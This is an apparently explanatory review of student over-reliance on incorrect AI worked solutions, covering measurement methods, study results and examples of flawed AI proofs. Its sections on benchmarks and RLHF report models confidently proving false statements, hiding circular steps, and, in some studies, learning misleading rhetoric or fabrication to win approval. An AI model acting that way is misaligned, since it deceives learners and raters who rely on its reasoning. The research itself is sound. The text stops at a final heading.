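# Why students accept plausible but incorrect AI reasoning, and which verification requirements reduce over-reliance

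## What over-reliance on a wrong solution is and how it is measured

Over-reliance on AI means accepting wrong output from an AI system. In mathematics, physics and other subjects that students learn by solving problems, this mostly happens when a student reads a chatbot's worked solution, finds it convincing and adopts it despite a mistake in the argument. Psychologists, computer scientists and mathematics educators study why this happens and what teachers or software can require of students to reduce it.

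Suppose a first-year student asks a chatbot whether every continuous function on the open interval from 0 to 1 is bounded, meaning that its values stay between two fixed numbers. The chatbot answers yes and cites the extreme value theorem, which it states as "a continuous function on an interval reaches a largest and a smallest value". The theorem is real, and the conclusion follows from this wording. But the theorem holds only on closed intervals, which include both their endpoints, and the function 1/x is a counterexample because it grows without limit near 0. (Current models would seldom make a mistake on such a standard question, but the example's flaw is easy to explain.) A student who has half forgotten the condition sees a named theorem and a clean deduction, and has no obvious reason to question the answer.

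A chatbot of this kind runs on a language model, a program that writes by repeatedly predicting a short fragment of text that is likely to come next and adding it. Developers train the model on a large body of writing, including textbooks and proofs, and then train it further, for instance on problems with known answers, which makes correct solutions more frequent. Nothing in this process guarantees that each line follows from the one before. The model can produce an invalid step that resembles the steps in good solutions, and the prose around it reads as smoothly as it would around a valid one.

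### The four outcomes

The student does not know in advance whether the solution is right. The solution can be right or wrong, and the student can accept or reject it, so there are four possible outcomes.

| | Student accepts | Student rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Solution is incorrect | Over-reliance | Error caught |
| Solution is correct | Correct acceptance | Under-reliance |

The false acceptance rate is the share of incorrect solutions that students accept. The false rejection rate is the share of correct solutions that they reject. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments on AI advice, uses over-reliance and under-reliance in the same sense as the table. Appropriate reliance covers the remaining two cells, though many researchers also require that the person tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. A student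 who accepts everything from a chatbot does not meet this stricter definition, even if the chatbot happens to be right all week.

In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) distinguish reliance, which is a behavior, from trust, which is a feeling, because someone can follow an adviser without trusting it, or trust an adviser in general and still reject a particular piece of advice. A student who thinks poorly of chatbots but submits a chatbot's proof anyway has relied on it. Questionnaires about trust therefore cannot replace a record of which solutions students accepted.

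Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated aid's output instead of searching for and weighing evidence oneself. It stems from trust and the wish to save effort, and it is only one route to over-reliance. The student in the example might read every line carefully, weigh the evidence, and still miss the endpoints. The usual remedy is a verification requirement, which is anything a course or tool obliges students to do before they may accept or submit AI output, such as writing their own attempt first or justifying each step. A requirement that gets students to examine the reasoning will not help much if they already examined it carefully and missed the error.

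### Why the false acceptance rate is not enough

To find out whether a requirement works, a teacher needs to count both the wrong solutions students accept and the correct ones they reject, with and without the requirement. If only accepted wrong solutions counted, a student who rejected everything would get a perfect score without having learned to spot errors. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) describes a test, still being designed, of how well job candidates work with AI. Candidates must leave correct statements unchanged as well as catch errors, because credit for caught errors alone would reward suspicion.

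An overall score can rise even if people get no better at rejecting incorrect advice. When most of the advice is correct, people can make more right decisions just by accepting more of it. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which adding explanations to AI advice raised the overall score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode incorrect advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and the analysis found no evidence that explanations helped participants tell correct advice from incorrect advice.

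We still need a way to separate a student's ability to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, called discrimination, from the student's general readiness to accept solutions. Signal detection theory, which psychologists and statisticians developed in the 1950s for decisions based on noisy evidence, provides measures of both. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposed using the theory for people whose job is to catch AI errors.

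Applied to students, the theory runs as follows. Each solution leaves the reader with some impression that something is off. Incorrect solutions leave a stronger impression on average, but the two groups overlap: some correct proofs look odd and some wrong ones look fine. The student sets a threshold and rejects whatever exceeds it. Treat an incorrect solution as the signal and rejection as the response, and write H for the share of incorrect solutions the student rejects and F for the share of correct solutions the student rejects. Then

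d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.75) is about 0.67 and z(0.25) is about −0.67. The first measure, d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance in standard deviations between the average impressions from incorrect and correct solutions. When d′ is zero, the student cannot tell the two apart. The second measure, the criterion c, is the position of the student's threshold relative to the midpoint between the two averages. It is positive when the student accepts solutions readily and negative when the student rejects them readily. Both formulas assume, mainly for convenience, that the impressions follow bell curves of equal width.

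Take two invented students, Mira and Tom, who each judge 100 incorrect and 100 correct solutions.

| | Mira | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect solutions rejected | 75 | 50 |
| Correct solutions rejected | 25 | 9 |
| False acceptance rate | 25% | 50% |
| False rejection rate | 25% | 9% |
| d′ | 1.35 | 1.34 |
| c | 0 | 0.67 |

Tom's false acceptance rate is twice Mira's, but their d′ is the same, so they are equally good at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. Tom needs stronger grounds before he rejects a solution. A stern warning might lower his threshold for rejecting to Mira's. He would then catch 25 more errors and discard 16 more correct solutions, but he would be no better at reading proofs. His d′ would rise only if what he notices changed.

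Computing d′ for the student who rejects everything requires a correction, because z is infinite at 0% and 100%. Peh and colleagues use a standard one, which adds one half to each count of rejections and one to each total. If the student rejects all of ten incorrect and all of ten correct solutions, H and F both equal 10.5/11 and d′ is exactly zero. The student therefore has no measured ability to tell incorrect solutions from correct ones, despite a perfect false acceptance rate of 0%.

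Whether Mira's threshold or Tom's is the better one depends on the chatbot and on the stakes. With as many wrong solutions as right ones, Mira decides correctly 75% of the time and Tom about 70%. Let the chatbot be wrong only once in ten and Mira stays at 75% while Tom rises to 87%, because he wastes fewer correct solutions. Peh and colleagues give the general rule. The best threshold, expressed as how many times likelier an impression must be to come from an incorrect solution than from a correct one before the student rejects, equals

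(share correct ÷ share incorrect) × (stake in a correct solution ÷ stake in an incorrect one)

where each stake is the value of deciding rightly plus the cost of deciding wrongly. With nine correct solutions for every incorrect one and equal stakes, the student should reject only when the impression is nine times likelier to come from an incorrect solution, which is a more accepting policy than even Tom's. If a missed error matters nine times as much as a needless rejection, perhaps because the student will carry a false theorem into the exam, the threshold falls back to one, which is Mira's. So Peh and colleagues speak of over-reliance when a person's criterion is too lenient for the stakes. Most experiments use the word more plainly, for each wrong answer a person accepts.

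Threshold and discrimination do change separately in practice. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026), 290 people judged whether sets of 16 words contained a given theme. Some saw recommendations that were prepared with GPT-4 and correct 70% of the time. They needed less evidence to declare a theme present than people who worked alone, but accuracy and d′ did not differ significantly between the groups, so accuracy alone would not have revealed the effect of the recommendations. The criterion in this experiment applied to the words rather than the AI's output, so it does not measure over-reliance directly.

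The sign of c depends on what counts as the signal. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) scores the acceptance of correct advice as a hit, which leaves d′ unchanged but reverses c. It pools ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions, by people ranging from dermatologists to online crowd workers. When people disagreed with the AI, they rejected incorrect advice in 80% of cases but accepted correct advice in only 34%. With rejection as the response, the formulas above give a d′ of roughly 0.4 and a c of roughly −0.6 for these pooled shares, which means that people tended to reject advice whether or not it was correct. They were mostly classifying images, reviews or headlines, which offer far less to inspect than a proof does.

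### Three kinds of study

Experiments on over-reliance differ in what they ask of participants, and a false acceptance rate from one design does not carry over to another.

In a judgment study, participants read a finished solution and say whether it is correct. When the solution is a proof, mathematics educators call this proof validation, which means reading an argument to decide whether it proves its claim. The researcher chooses how many solutions are wrong and where the flaws lie, so both rates, d′ and c can all be calculated. Wrong solutions can be hard to obtain. Peh and colleagues instructed a current commercial model to state a falsehood about a candidate's materials, and it refused in all five runs, so they now use separate code to insert errors into the model's draft after it has replied. Inserted errors may be easier or harder to find than the ones a model makes unprompted. The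 larger limitation is that participants know their task is to judge, so a judgment study probably overestimates how well students detect errors at home, where nobody has told them to look.

An adoption study gives participants a question and an AI's answer, then records their final answer. Schemmer and colleagues point out that a participant who agrees with the AI may have weighed its advice or may already have held the same view, and a plain acceptance rate doesn't distinguish the two. They therefore collect an answer before showing the advice and analyse only the cases where that answer differs from the AI's. They measure how often participants with a wrong first answer switch to correct advice, and how often those with a right first answer keep it against incorrect advice. Raees and Papangelis found some version of this two-step procedure in 20 of their 22 experiments.

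*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) measured over-reliance in a trivia tournament with 23 experienced players and 16 AI systems. Teams agreed on a guess, saw answers from two AI teammates with confidence scores and explanations, and then chose a final answer. Recording the initial guess let the researchers attribute changes to the AI. Across 1,440 such decisions, they measured over-reliance at 1.7% and under-reliance at 3.9%. They separately recorded what they call delegation, where teams let an AI answer without seeing its output first. A student who pastes in a solution unread is delegating, and studies that give participants a solution to consider can't observe this.

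The two-step procedure has drawbacks for research on students. Asking for a first answer is itself a verification requirement, so the measurement may reduce the over-reliance it is meant to record. The procedure also narrows the definition of over-reliance, because the formula that Raees and Papangelis list counts only people who abandon a correct first answer for the AI's wrong one. It excludes students who make the same mistake as the chatbot, or who don't know how to begin and copy its answer. Most experiments in their review recruited crowd workers for tasks with a fixed set of answers, and few measures exist for output that can be partly right, such as a ten-line proof with one wrong line.

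In a free-use study, students use a chatbot however they like, and researchers analyse the records afterwards. *Do Students Rely on AI?* (Zheng, Hao and colleagues, 2025) analysed 315 conversations that 182 university students had with ChatGPT-4 during short science, mathematics, economics and public health quizzes in autumn 2023. Because students often have no first answer to record, the researchers instead coded whether ChatGPT was correct, whether it addressed the question, whether the student followed it, and whether the submitted answer was right. GPT-4o assigned the first three codes and matched human coders in a little over 85% of the cases the humans checked.

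ChatGPT was wrong in 56 conversations, and students followed it in 30 of them. In 17 of those 30, students still submitted a correct answer, so "following" must include cases where they repaired the advice or used only part of it, or where the coding was wrong. Zheng and colleagues conclude that students did not over-rely, partly because 46 ignored correct, relevant advice and failed, while only 13 followed wrong advice and failed. But ChatGPT gave 212 correct and relevant answers and 56 wrong ones, so the two failures occurred at nearly the same rate, 22% and 23%.

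Observing free use also reveals behavior that no staged task can, for instance that 87 of the 182 students consulted ChatGPT on one quiz problem and then never again. However, researchers cannot control where the chatbot makes errors. It presumably makes more of them on hard problems, where students would also have struggled alone. When a student follows a wrong answer on such a problem, researchers cannot tell from the conversation record whether the student would have solved it without the chatbot.

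## Why incorrect AI solutions look correct

A student who gets stuck halfway through a proof usually leaves signs of it, such as a crossed-out line, a vague phrase or a step that looks forced. A chatbot's wrong solution rarely contains such signs. It reads equally smoothly throughout, so readers can't find the mistake by looking for where the writing gets worse. Numbered steps, displayed equations and a boxed answer also make the solution look like a textbook page, where editors have usually removed the errors.

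Layout can affect AI graders' scores too. In *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026), experts graded more than 1,300 proofs written by five language models, and seven models then graded the same proofs. Two of the AI graders, Qwen 2.5 Max and Llama 4 Maverick, gave slightly higher scores to proofs with denser mathematical typesetting (correlations of about 0.17 and 0.16), but GPT-5.2 Pro did not. Students may not show the same tendency.

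A confident tone doesn't mean a solution is correct either. In February 2026, eleven mathematicians published First Proof, a set of ten problems from their own research. When they tried the problems on AI models, the models gave confident proofs for all ten, and only two were correct (Howlett, 2026, *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*). Newer models do much better, but the failed proofs are still useful because the mathematicians explained the errors.

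*Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (Banerjee and Bhattacharjee, 2026) examines eight proofs for the same faults. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a mid-tier model, wrote them for three of these problems. All eight were wrong, and each relied on at least one claim stated without a proof or citation. In one, the model wrote that two probability measures were equivalent and called this "a fundamental result in constructive field theory". The claim was false, and it was the point the problem was testing. Everything after it followed correctly. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee found no citations that they could confirm were invented, so looking up the references would not have exposed the errors.

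Banerjee and Bhattacharjee also built a program that searched for phrases such as "well-known" and "standard argument" and had a second model judge each match. It found an unjustified claim in four of the eight proofs. The other four had no such phrase, because the model had used a real theorem or formula in a setting where it does not hold, much like applying the extreme value theorem on an open interval. They suspect that stronger models misapply theorems and formulas more often than they make unjustified claims, though eight proofs are too few to confirm this.

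### How to catch each kind of error

Errors in worked solutions differ in what a student has to do to find them.

| Error | What exposes it | Can the final result still be right? |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic slip | Redoing the calculation or substituting the answer back | Rarely |
| Misread diagram | Comparing the solution's set-up with the picture | Sometimes, by luck |
| Skipped step | Writing out the missing reason | Often |
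| Circular argument | Listing what each line relies on | Often |
| Proof of a false or altered statement | Testing small cases, and comparing what the solution proves with what the question asked | Only as the answer to a different question |

A student can find an arithmetic slip without understanding the method, but finding a misread diagram takes more care because the error comes before the first equation, and all the algebra after it can be correct. *Using Large Language Models in Physics Education* (2026) describes a mechanics problem in which models failed to identify a force on an inclined plane as horizontal rather than parallel to the slope. On a slope of angle θ, a horizontal force F has a component of only F cos θ along the slope. Its other component, F sin θ, changes how hard the object presses on the surface and therefore the friction.

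Skipped steps are harder to judge because every readable proof leaves some steps out. Gonzalez and colleagues found many proofs that were sound in outline but had a small, fatal gap. In some, the gap was a confusion between pointwise convergence, where a sequence of functions approaches its limit at each point separately, and uniform convergence, where it does so at a common rate everywhere. For example, the functions x, x², x³ and so on are continuous on the interval from 0 to 1, endpoints included, and converge pointwise. But their limit jumps at 1, so a proof that needs a continuous limit can't rely on pointwise convergence alone. In one of the First Proof problems, the model produced a proof that looked complete. It smoothed a surface correctly near each corner but never checked that the separate pieces fitted together.

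An AI solution can change the problem by adding an assumption that is easy to miss. In an algorithms problem about arbitrary graphs, one of the models Gonzalez and colleagues tested assumed that the graph was finite, which allowed its induction to end. The argument therefore covered only part of the problem.

### A circular proof of a true theorem

*Ask What ChatGPT Can do for Math. III* (2026), an article in CMS Notes, the newsletter of the Canadian Mathematical Society, analyses a circular proof about lattices written by an unspecified version of ChatGPT.

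A lattice is an ordered set in which any two elements x and y have a least upper bound, the join x ∨ y, and a greatest lower bound, the meet x ∧ y. The divisors of 12 form a lattice if "below" means "divides". The join of 4 and 6 is then their least common multiple, 12, and their meet is their greatest common divisor, 2. A lattice is distributive if all its elements satisfy

x ∧ (y ∨ z) = (x ∧ y) ∨ (x ∧ z)

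An element is join-irreducible if it is neither the bottom element nor the join of two smaller elements. The join-irreducible divisors of 12 are 2, 3 and 4. An element p is join-prime if p ≤ x ∨ y always implies p ≤ x or p ≤ y.

The prompt was to prove that a finite lattice is distributive if all its join-irreducible elements are join-prime. This theorem is true. ChatGPT's proof runs as follows:

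1. Because the lattice is finite, x is a join of join-irreducible elements, x = a₁ ∨ … ∨ aₙ.
2. Then x ∧ (y ∨ z) = (a₁ ∨ … ∨ aₙ) ∧ (y ∨ z).
3. If aᵢ ≤ y ∨ z, then aᵢ ≤ y or aᵢ ≤ z, because aᵢ is join-prime.
4. Thus x ∧ (y ∨ z) = (x ∧ y) ∨ (x ∧ z), and the lattice is distributive.

The first three lines are correct. Line 2 only substitutes for x, and line 3 only applies the hypothesis. But line 3 concerns each aᵢ on its own, while line 2 takes the meet of y ∨ z with all of them joined together. To get from these to line 4, the argument needs a line that ChatGPT left out:

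(a₁ ∨ … ∨ aₙ) ∧ (y ∨ z) = (a₁ ∧ (y ∨ z)) ∨ … ∨ (aₙ ∧ (y ∨ z))

This line assumes that meet distributes over join, which the proof was supposed to establish. The word "Thus" in line 4 hides the assumption.

The missing line is false in some lattices. For example, M₃ has a bottom element 0, a top element 1 and three elements a, b and c between them, none of which lies below another. In M₃, (a ∨ b) ∧ c = 1 ∧ c = c, but (a ∧ c) ∨ (b ∧ c) = 0 ∨ 0 = 0. M₃ does not contradict the theorem, because its middle elements are join-irreducible but not join-prime. For instance, a lies below b ∨ c = 1 but not below b or c.

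Because the theorem is true, the missing line is true in every lattice that meets the theorem's condition. A student who tests the line on such lattices will find that it holds every time. Looking up the theorem won't help either, since the textbook will confirm it. To find the gap, the student has to ask why line 4 follows from line 3.

A valid proof uses almost the same ideas. Let j be any join-irreducible element below x ∧ (y ∨ z). Then j ≤ x, and j ≤ y ∨ z, so j ≤ y or j ≤ z because j is join-prime. So j lies below x ∧ y or x ∧ z, and in either case below (x ∧ y) ∨ (x ∧ z). Since x ∧ (y ∨ z) is the join of all join-irreducible elements below it, it also lies below (x ∧ y) ∨ (x ∧ z). The opposite inequality holds in every lattice, so the two sides are equal. This proof breaks the whole left-hand side into join-irreducible elements, whereas ChatGPT broke up only x.

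CMS Notes also gives an example in which the statement is false. ChatGPT was asked whether, in a finite modular lattice, a join-irreducible element below b ∨ c must lie below b or below c. It said yes, claiming that modularity allows one to distribute the inequality over the join. But modularity is a weaker condition than distributivity, and the three middle elements of the five-element modular lattice M₃ give a counterexample. Testing M₃ is enough to catch this error, whereas the circular proof could not have been caught by testing examples.

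### How often models make errors on student work

Frontier models now prove research theorems and make fewer errors on routine coursework than before. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović et al., 2026) describes MathArena, a platform that regularly tests new models on mathematics. In its September 2026 edition, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote computer-checked proofs for 47% of 53 results from recent papers. On the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, the best model available before the contest scored just under 5%, and GPT-5.5 scored 98% on the 2026 contest. Most of the error rates below come from older models and probably overstate how often today's best ones fail on the same tasks.

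Physics problems with pictures have caused many of the errors. Deutsch and Oca (2026), in *Evaluating Engineering Students’ Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions*, gave GPT-5.1 screenshots of multiple-choice questions, 100 times each. It chose the correct option in 76% of trials on 20 questions from the Force Concept Inventory, a test of basic mechanics, and in 57% of trials on 26 questions from the Conceptual Survey of Electricity and Magnetism. GPT-5.1 answered eleven of the mechanics questions correctly every time and three of them never. On two of those three it picked the same wrong option in all 100 trials, so a student who asked again to see whether the answer changed would only have seen it confirmed. The model had to reply with a single letter, and it might have done better with room to work. (When Deutsch and Oca showed students two of the wrong answers with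 short explanations, most students rejected them.)

The mechanics test has been public for decades, so a model may have been trained on its questions. Tufino, Giovanzana and colleagues (2026), in *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory*, avoided this problem with a new 21-question test on relative motion that was not online. Over 30 trials per question, Gemini 3 Flash averaged 97%, Gemini 3 Pro 89% and GPT-5.2 73%, compared with 62% for 267 first-year physics students. GPT-5.2 ran with its reasoning mode off, and turning it on raised the score to 85–86%. Most errors came from misdescribing the picture rather than wrong physics. GPT-5.2 failed one question about adding velocities in all 30 trials, although about 84% of the students got it right. Students therefore can't assume that a chatbot will be reliable on questions they find easy.

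The same gap between performance on text-only problems and problems with images appears in ordinary textbook exercises. In *Assessing AI in Introductory Physics Problem Solving*, Bralin and Rebello (2026) tested o4-mini, a 2025 model, on 1,203 end-of-chapter problems. It solved 96% of the text-only problems and 79% of those with an image. The scores depended only on the final answer, so a correct answer with faulty reasoning counted as a success.

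The QEDBENCH experts read and graded proofs for 272 late undergraduate and early graduate problems, passing a proof if it was complete apart from minor flaws in the writing. Gemini 3.0 Pro passed on 86% of the problems and GPT-5 Pro on 77%. Pass rates varied widely by subject for some models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed on every problem in differential equations but on only 27% in combinatorics, where proofs more often require building a new object than following a known method.

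A chatbot can also make errors when it has the right answer. In *Can We Trust LLMs as a Tutor for Our Students?* (Herklotz, Ippisch and Haensch, 2025), 70 students took a mock statistics exam on a platform where GPT-4 commented on each answer. The model received the instructor's solutions, yet about 7% of its 2,389 comments contained errors, or two to three per student. The study used a 2023 version of GPT-4 and counted anything that might mislead a first-semester student as an error, from technical inaccuracies to wrong explanations of a concept. When only about one comment in fourteen contains an error, readers may stop expecting errors.

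All these tests gave the model a question that had a correct answer. But students also misremember theorems, copy problems wrongly and ask for proofs of false statements. Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025) tested how models respond to such requests in *BrokenMath*. They took problems from 2025 mathematics competitions, used a model to turn each into a plausible false statement, and had a former International Mathematical Olympiad medallist check the results. For example, a problem that asked for all functions satisfying a certain equation became a request to prove that a nonzero solution exists, when none does.

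GPT-5 produced a "proof" for 28.5% of the 501 false statements, Gemini 3 Pro for 33.1% and DeepSeek-V3.1 for 70.1%. On problems that called for a proof, GPT-5's rate was 21% when it could solve the original problem and 47% when it could not. Bogus proofs were thus more common on harder problems, where a student is probably least able to spot them. Telling DeepSeek-V3.1 to check the statement before proving it lowered its rate by 34 percentage points, but Petrov and colleagues found no remedy that eliminated the problem.

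Some newer models have almost stopped doing this. MathArena has a similar test, BrokenArXiv, which since August 2026 has used claims that recent research papers refuted. GPT-6 Astra claimed a proof in none of its 168 responses to the August edition. In 77 it identified the statement as false, and in the other 91 it said it could not find a proof.

Other current models do worse. BrokenArXiv awards three points for identifying the statement as false, two for openly failing to prove it or openly changing it, one for changing it silently, and none for claiming to prove it. A model that always declined to prove the statement would score 67%. Gemini 4 Argon scored 40% in October, so at least 40% of its responses earned one point or none. In those responses, the model claimed to prove the false statement or a changed version that was still false, or it replaced the statement without notice. Dekoninck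 and colleagues found that no open model beat the 67% baseline either. These are research-level claims, and a false statement from a first-year course is presumably easier to recognize.

### Training on human approval

Developers train chatbots partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate or compare answers and training makes the kinds they prefer more frequent. If the raters overlook an error, training rewards a convincing wrong answer as much as a correct one. It could therefore favor solutions whose errors are hard to see.

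Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, reported that after RLHF, a model's output convinced people more often but was not more often correct. People had three to ten minutes to judge the model's answers to reading questions and its computer programs. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, later reviewed the code and found major bugs that made the training unrealistic and easy to exploit. They corrected one of the experiments and found no evidence for the original claim. They also point out that the reward in the programming experiment came from passing the two easiest tests for each problem, so it did not measure human approval.

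Other experiments do link approval to misleading language. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared a model before and after RLHF on the Marketplace benchmark. The share of responses with the top satisfaction rating rose to more than 80%, while unverified claims, empty rhetoric, weasel words and paltering (misleading people with true statements) became more frequent. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) found more misaligned behavior, including fabrication, in models trained only to change a listener's beliefs. Combining a reward that also accounted for how the model persuaded with explicit guidance and a better starting model made the models better behaved and more persuasive. These tasks don't require each line to follow from the last, as a mathematical solution does. A direct test for mathematics would show students wrong solutions from the same model before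 and after RLHF, which none of these experiments did.

Models can also learn to bluff without human raters. *Euston* (2026) points out that a model trained to solve problems learns that it can earn a reward only by answering. Rewarding the model only for calling statements false could teach it to reject every statement, so *Euston* trains on matched pairs of true and false statements.

Replacing human raters with AI graders leaves much of the incentive to produce solutions that merely look correct. Gonzalez and colleagues tested seven AI graders. The strongest, GPT-5.2 Pro, passed 38% of the proofs that experts had failed, and Llama 4 Maverick passed 75%.

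## How often students miss the errors, and what that does to their learning

How often students miss an AI's errors varies widely between studies. In one, engineering students rejected 92% of the wrong solutions researchers showed them. In another, learners who could earn a bonus for reporting a chatbot's errors had only about a 15% chance of reporting one. The two studies involved different subjects, errors and tasks.

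### Errors planted in a statistics chatbot

Li, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, built a chatbot to teach introductory statistics on an online course site similar to Coursera. They programmed it to make specific factual errors about the topic being taught. The 177 participants, who included college students and adult learners, worked through practice problems and could ask the chatbot for help whenever they liked. They could also use an online textbook or a search engine. Each chatbot response had a button for reporting problems, and the researchers offered a small bonus for reports.

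Few participants caught the errors. The 15% figure comes from Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), a press release from the institute where Li works. On the same practice problems, participants got 25 to 30% right if their chatbot made errors and 60 to 66% right if it made none.

Learners did not necessarily accept the other 85% of the errors. Some may have doubted an answer without pressing the button, or skipped a wrong sentence that had no bearing on the problem. The practice scores give a second, rougher estimate. At the midpoint of each range, accuracy fell from 63% to about 28%, so the errors made learners miss a little over half of the problems they would otherwise have got right. Many unreported errors evidently ended up in learners' work. To judge how well learners told wrong answers from correct ones, we would need to know the share of correct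 answers they reported by mistake as well as the 15% of errors they reported.

The study was a quasi-experiment, meaning that students were not assigned to groups purely at random. Li and colleagues used statistical methods to estimate the effect of the errors, but other differences between the groups may explain part of the gap in practice scores.

Non-native English speakers and people with less chatbot experience were less likely to report errors. Women and people who knew less statistics beforehand lost more accuracy on the practice problems when the chatbot was wrong. A group can lose more accuracy without reporting fewer errors, for example if its members take more of their answers from the chatbot.

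### When judging is the whole task

Deutsch and Oca showed 38 engineering students four multiple-choice physics questions, each with the option GPT-5.1 had chosen and a brief reason for it, and asked them directly whether the solutions were correct. All the students had taken, or were taking, a course in mechanics or in electricity and magnetism. They were told not to use AI.

| Question | GPT-5.1's solution | Students who accepted it | Students who rejected it |
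|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanics 1 | Incorrect | 2 | 36 |
| Electricity and magnetism 1 | Incorrect | 4 | 34 |
| Mechanics 2 | Correct | 34 | 4 |
| Electricity and magnetism 2 | Correct | 26 | 12 |

Students together accepted 6 of the 76 incorrect solutions they saw, a false acceptance rate of 7.9%. They rejected 16 of the 76 correct ones, a false rejection rate of 21.1%. Deutsch and Oca write in one passage that students were worse at rejecting incorrect solutions than at accepting correct ones, but their counts show the reverse. Their conclusion that engineering students do not reliably detect such errors is also hard to reconcile with the students' rejection of 92% of the incorrect solutions.

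The pooled counts give a d′ of about 2.2 and a c of about −0.3, which means the students told correct and incorrect solutions apart well and leaned slightly towards rejection. With only four solutions, both values depend heavily on the choice of questions, and one question produced 12 of the 16 false rejections.

Half of the solutions in the survey were wrong, a far higher share than a student would meet in ordinary coursework. Suppose students used a chatbot that is wrong one time in ten, and caught errors and rejected correct solutions at the same rates as in the survey. In every 100 solutions, they would catch about nine of the ten errors and reject about 19 correct solutions, or about two for each error caught. They might respond by accepting more solutions, and then miss more errors.

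The students' confidence did not indicate whether they were right. They reported high confidence in most of their judgments, whether correct or not, including several of the six false acceptances.

Deutsch and Oca also report that students who used AI more often did worse (a correlation of −0.36). They describe this as lower accuracy in detecting the model's errors, but they computed it from the total number of correct judgments, and 16 of the 22 mistakes were rejections of correct solutions. The correlation therefore doesn't show that frequent users accept more errors. It also seems to conflict with the statistics study, where people with less chatbot experience reported fewer errors. However, current frequency of use and amount of experience are different measures, and neither study varied them experimentally.

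Young children can do well at this kind of task too. In *When the Robotic Maths Tutor is Wrong*, Helal, Holthaus and colleagues had 77 pupils in Years 3 to 5 (roughly seven to ten years old) interact with Pepper, a humanoid robot that used ChatGPT. Most pupils could tell the robot's correct answers from its incorrect ones, whatever their year group. Their ability to do so differed significantly depending on whether they had answered the maths question correctly themselves.

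A child who can work out the answer can compare it with the robot's, and an engineering student who knows the right option in a multiple-choice question can make the same kind of comparison. Both can detect an error without finding the faulty step. Comparing answers doesn't help with an argument like the circular lattice proof, where the conclusion is true and only the reasoning fails, so these good results may not extend to proofs.

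### When nobody asks students to look

The quiz records that Zheng and colleagues analysed come from a setting closer to everyday use. The students normally worked with more knowledgeable peer tutors in weekly sessions, but ChatGPT-4 replaced the tutors for the first half hour of some sessions, and nobody asked the students to judge its answers.

By their count, students followed ChatGPT in 54% of the conversations where it was wrong and 62% of those where its answer was correct and relevant. That difference could easily be due to chance, so there is little sign that students told good advice from bad. (In an Estonian experiment on short lessons about AI, students accepted 52.1% of the AI's incorrect suggestions.) More surprisingly, ChatGPT's correctness had almost no relation to whether students answered the quiz question correctly. They did so in 47% of conversations with correct, relevant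 advice and 46% of those with wrong advice.

Part of the reason is that many students asked for only a piece of the solution. Two students asked how heat relates to entropy, and ChatGPT gave both the correct formula, ΔS = Q/T, where Q is the heat and T the temperature. One correctly divided 100 by 293, but the other divided by 20, apparently leaving the temperature in degrees Celsius instead of converting it to kelvin. Zheng and colleagues call it a failed application when a student misapplies a correct answer from ChatGPT, and this was the most common outcome, occurring in 66 of the 315 conversations.

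The coding may also have made the results less precise, because Zheng and colleagues counted a response as wrong if it contradicted itself. In one conversation, ChatGPT gave two values for the same calculation, −617.00 and then −618.67, and the second was correct. A student who used the second value would have gotten the right answer from a response coded as wrong, so the 54% is only an approximate false acceptance rate.

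Zheng and colleagues also trained programs to predict whether a student would follow ChatGPT's advice. The best ones were right in 78% of the conversations held back for testing, compared with 52% for always guessing "yes". In one of these programs, the strongest predictor was how closely the student's message resembled the quiz question. Students who put the question to ChatGPT almost as written were more likely to use its advice, perhaps because they received a full solution they could follow. The programs did not distinguish between following good advice and following bad advice.

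*Developing an LLM-Based Feedback System Grounded in Evidence-Centered Design* (Maus, Kieser and colleagues, 2025) compared how correct AI feedback seemed to students with how correct it was. The researchers offered practice problems to participants in the first round of the German Physics Olympiad, a national contest for secondary school students. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, commented on a student's first attempt, the student revised it, and the model commented again. For each problem, the model had a list of the concepts, assumptions, formulas and steps that a good solution should contain. Even so, two readers found errors in 13 of the 64 cases that students rated, or about 20%, ranging from slips in calculation to wrong physical concepts.

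Students rated whether the feedback seemed factually correct on a scale from 1 to 5, and the average was 4.4. Maus and colleagues compared ratings for correct and incorrect feedback on the problem that most students had attempted. The 27 students who received correct feedback rated it 4.3 on average, and the nine who received incorrect feedback rated it 4.0. The test statistic implies that a randomly chosen student with correct feedback would have given a higher rating than a randomly chosen student with incorrect feedback about 61% of the time, counting ties as half. If the ratings carried no information about correctness, this figure would be 50%. The difference was not statistically significant, but with only nine students in one group, the test could have missed a real difference.

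Only two students pointed out errors in their written comments. More may have noticed them, since comments were optional and the question was about the feedback as a whole. One student who gave the lowest rating had drawn the axes in an unusual direction, and the feedback had marked this correct solution as wrong. The student presumably noticed the error because it contradicted work they were sure of.

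### Why the rates differ so much

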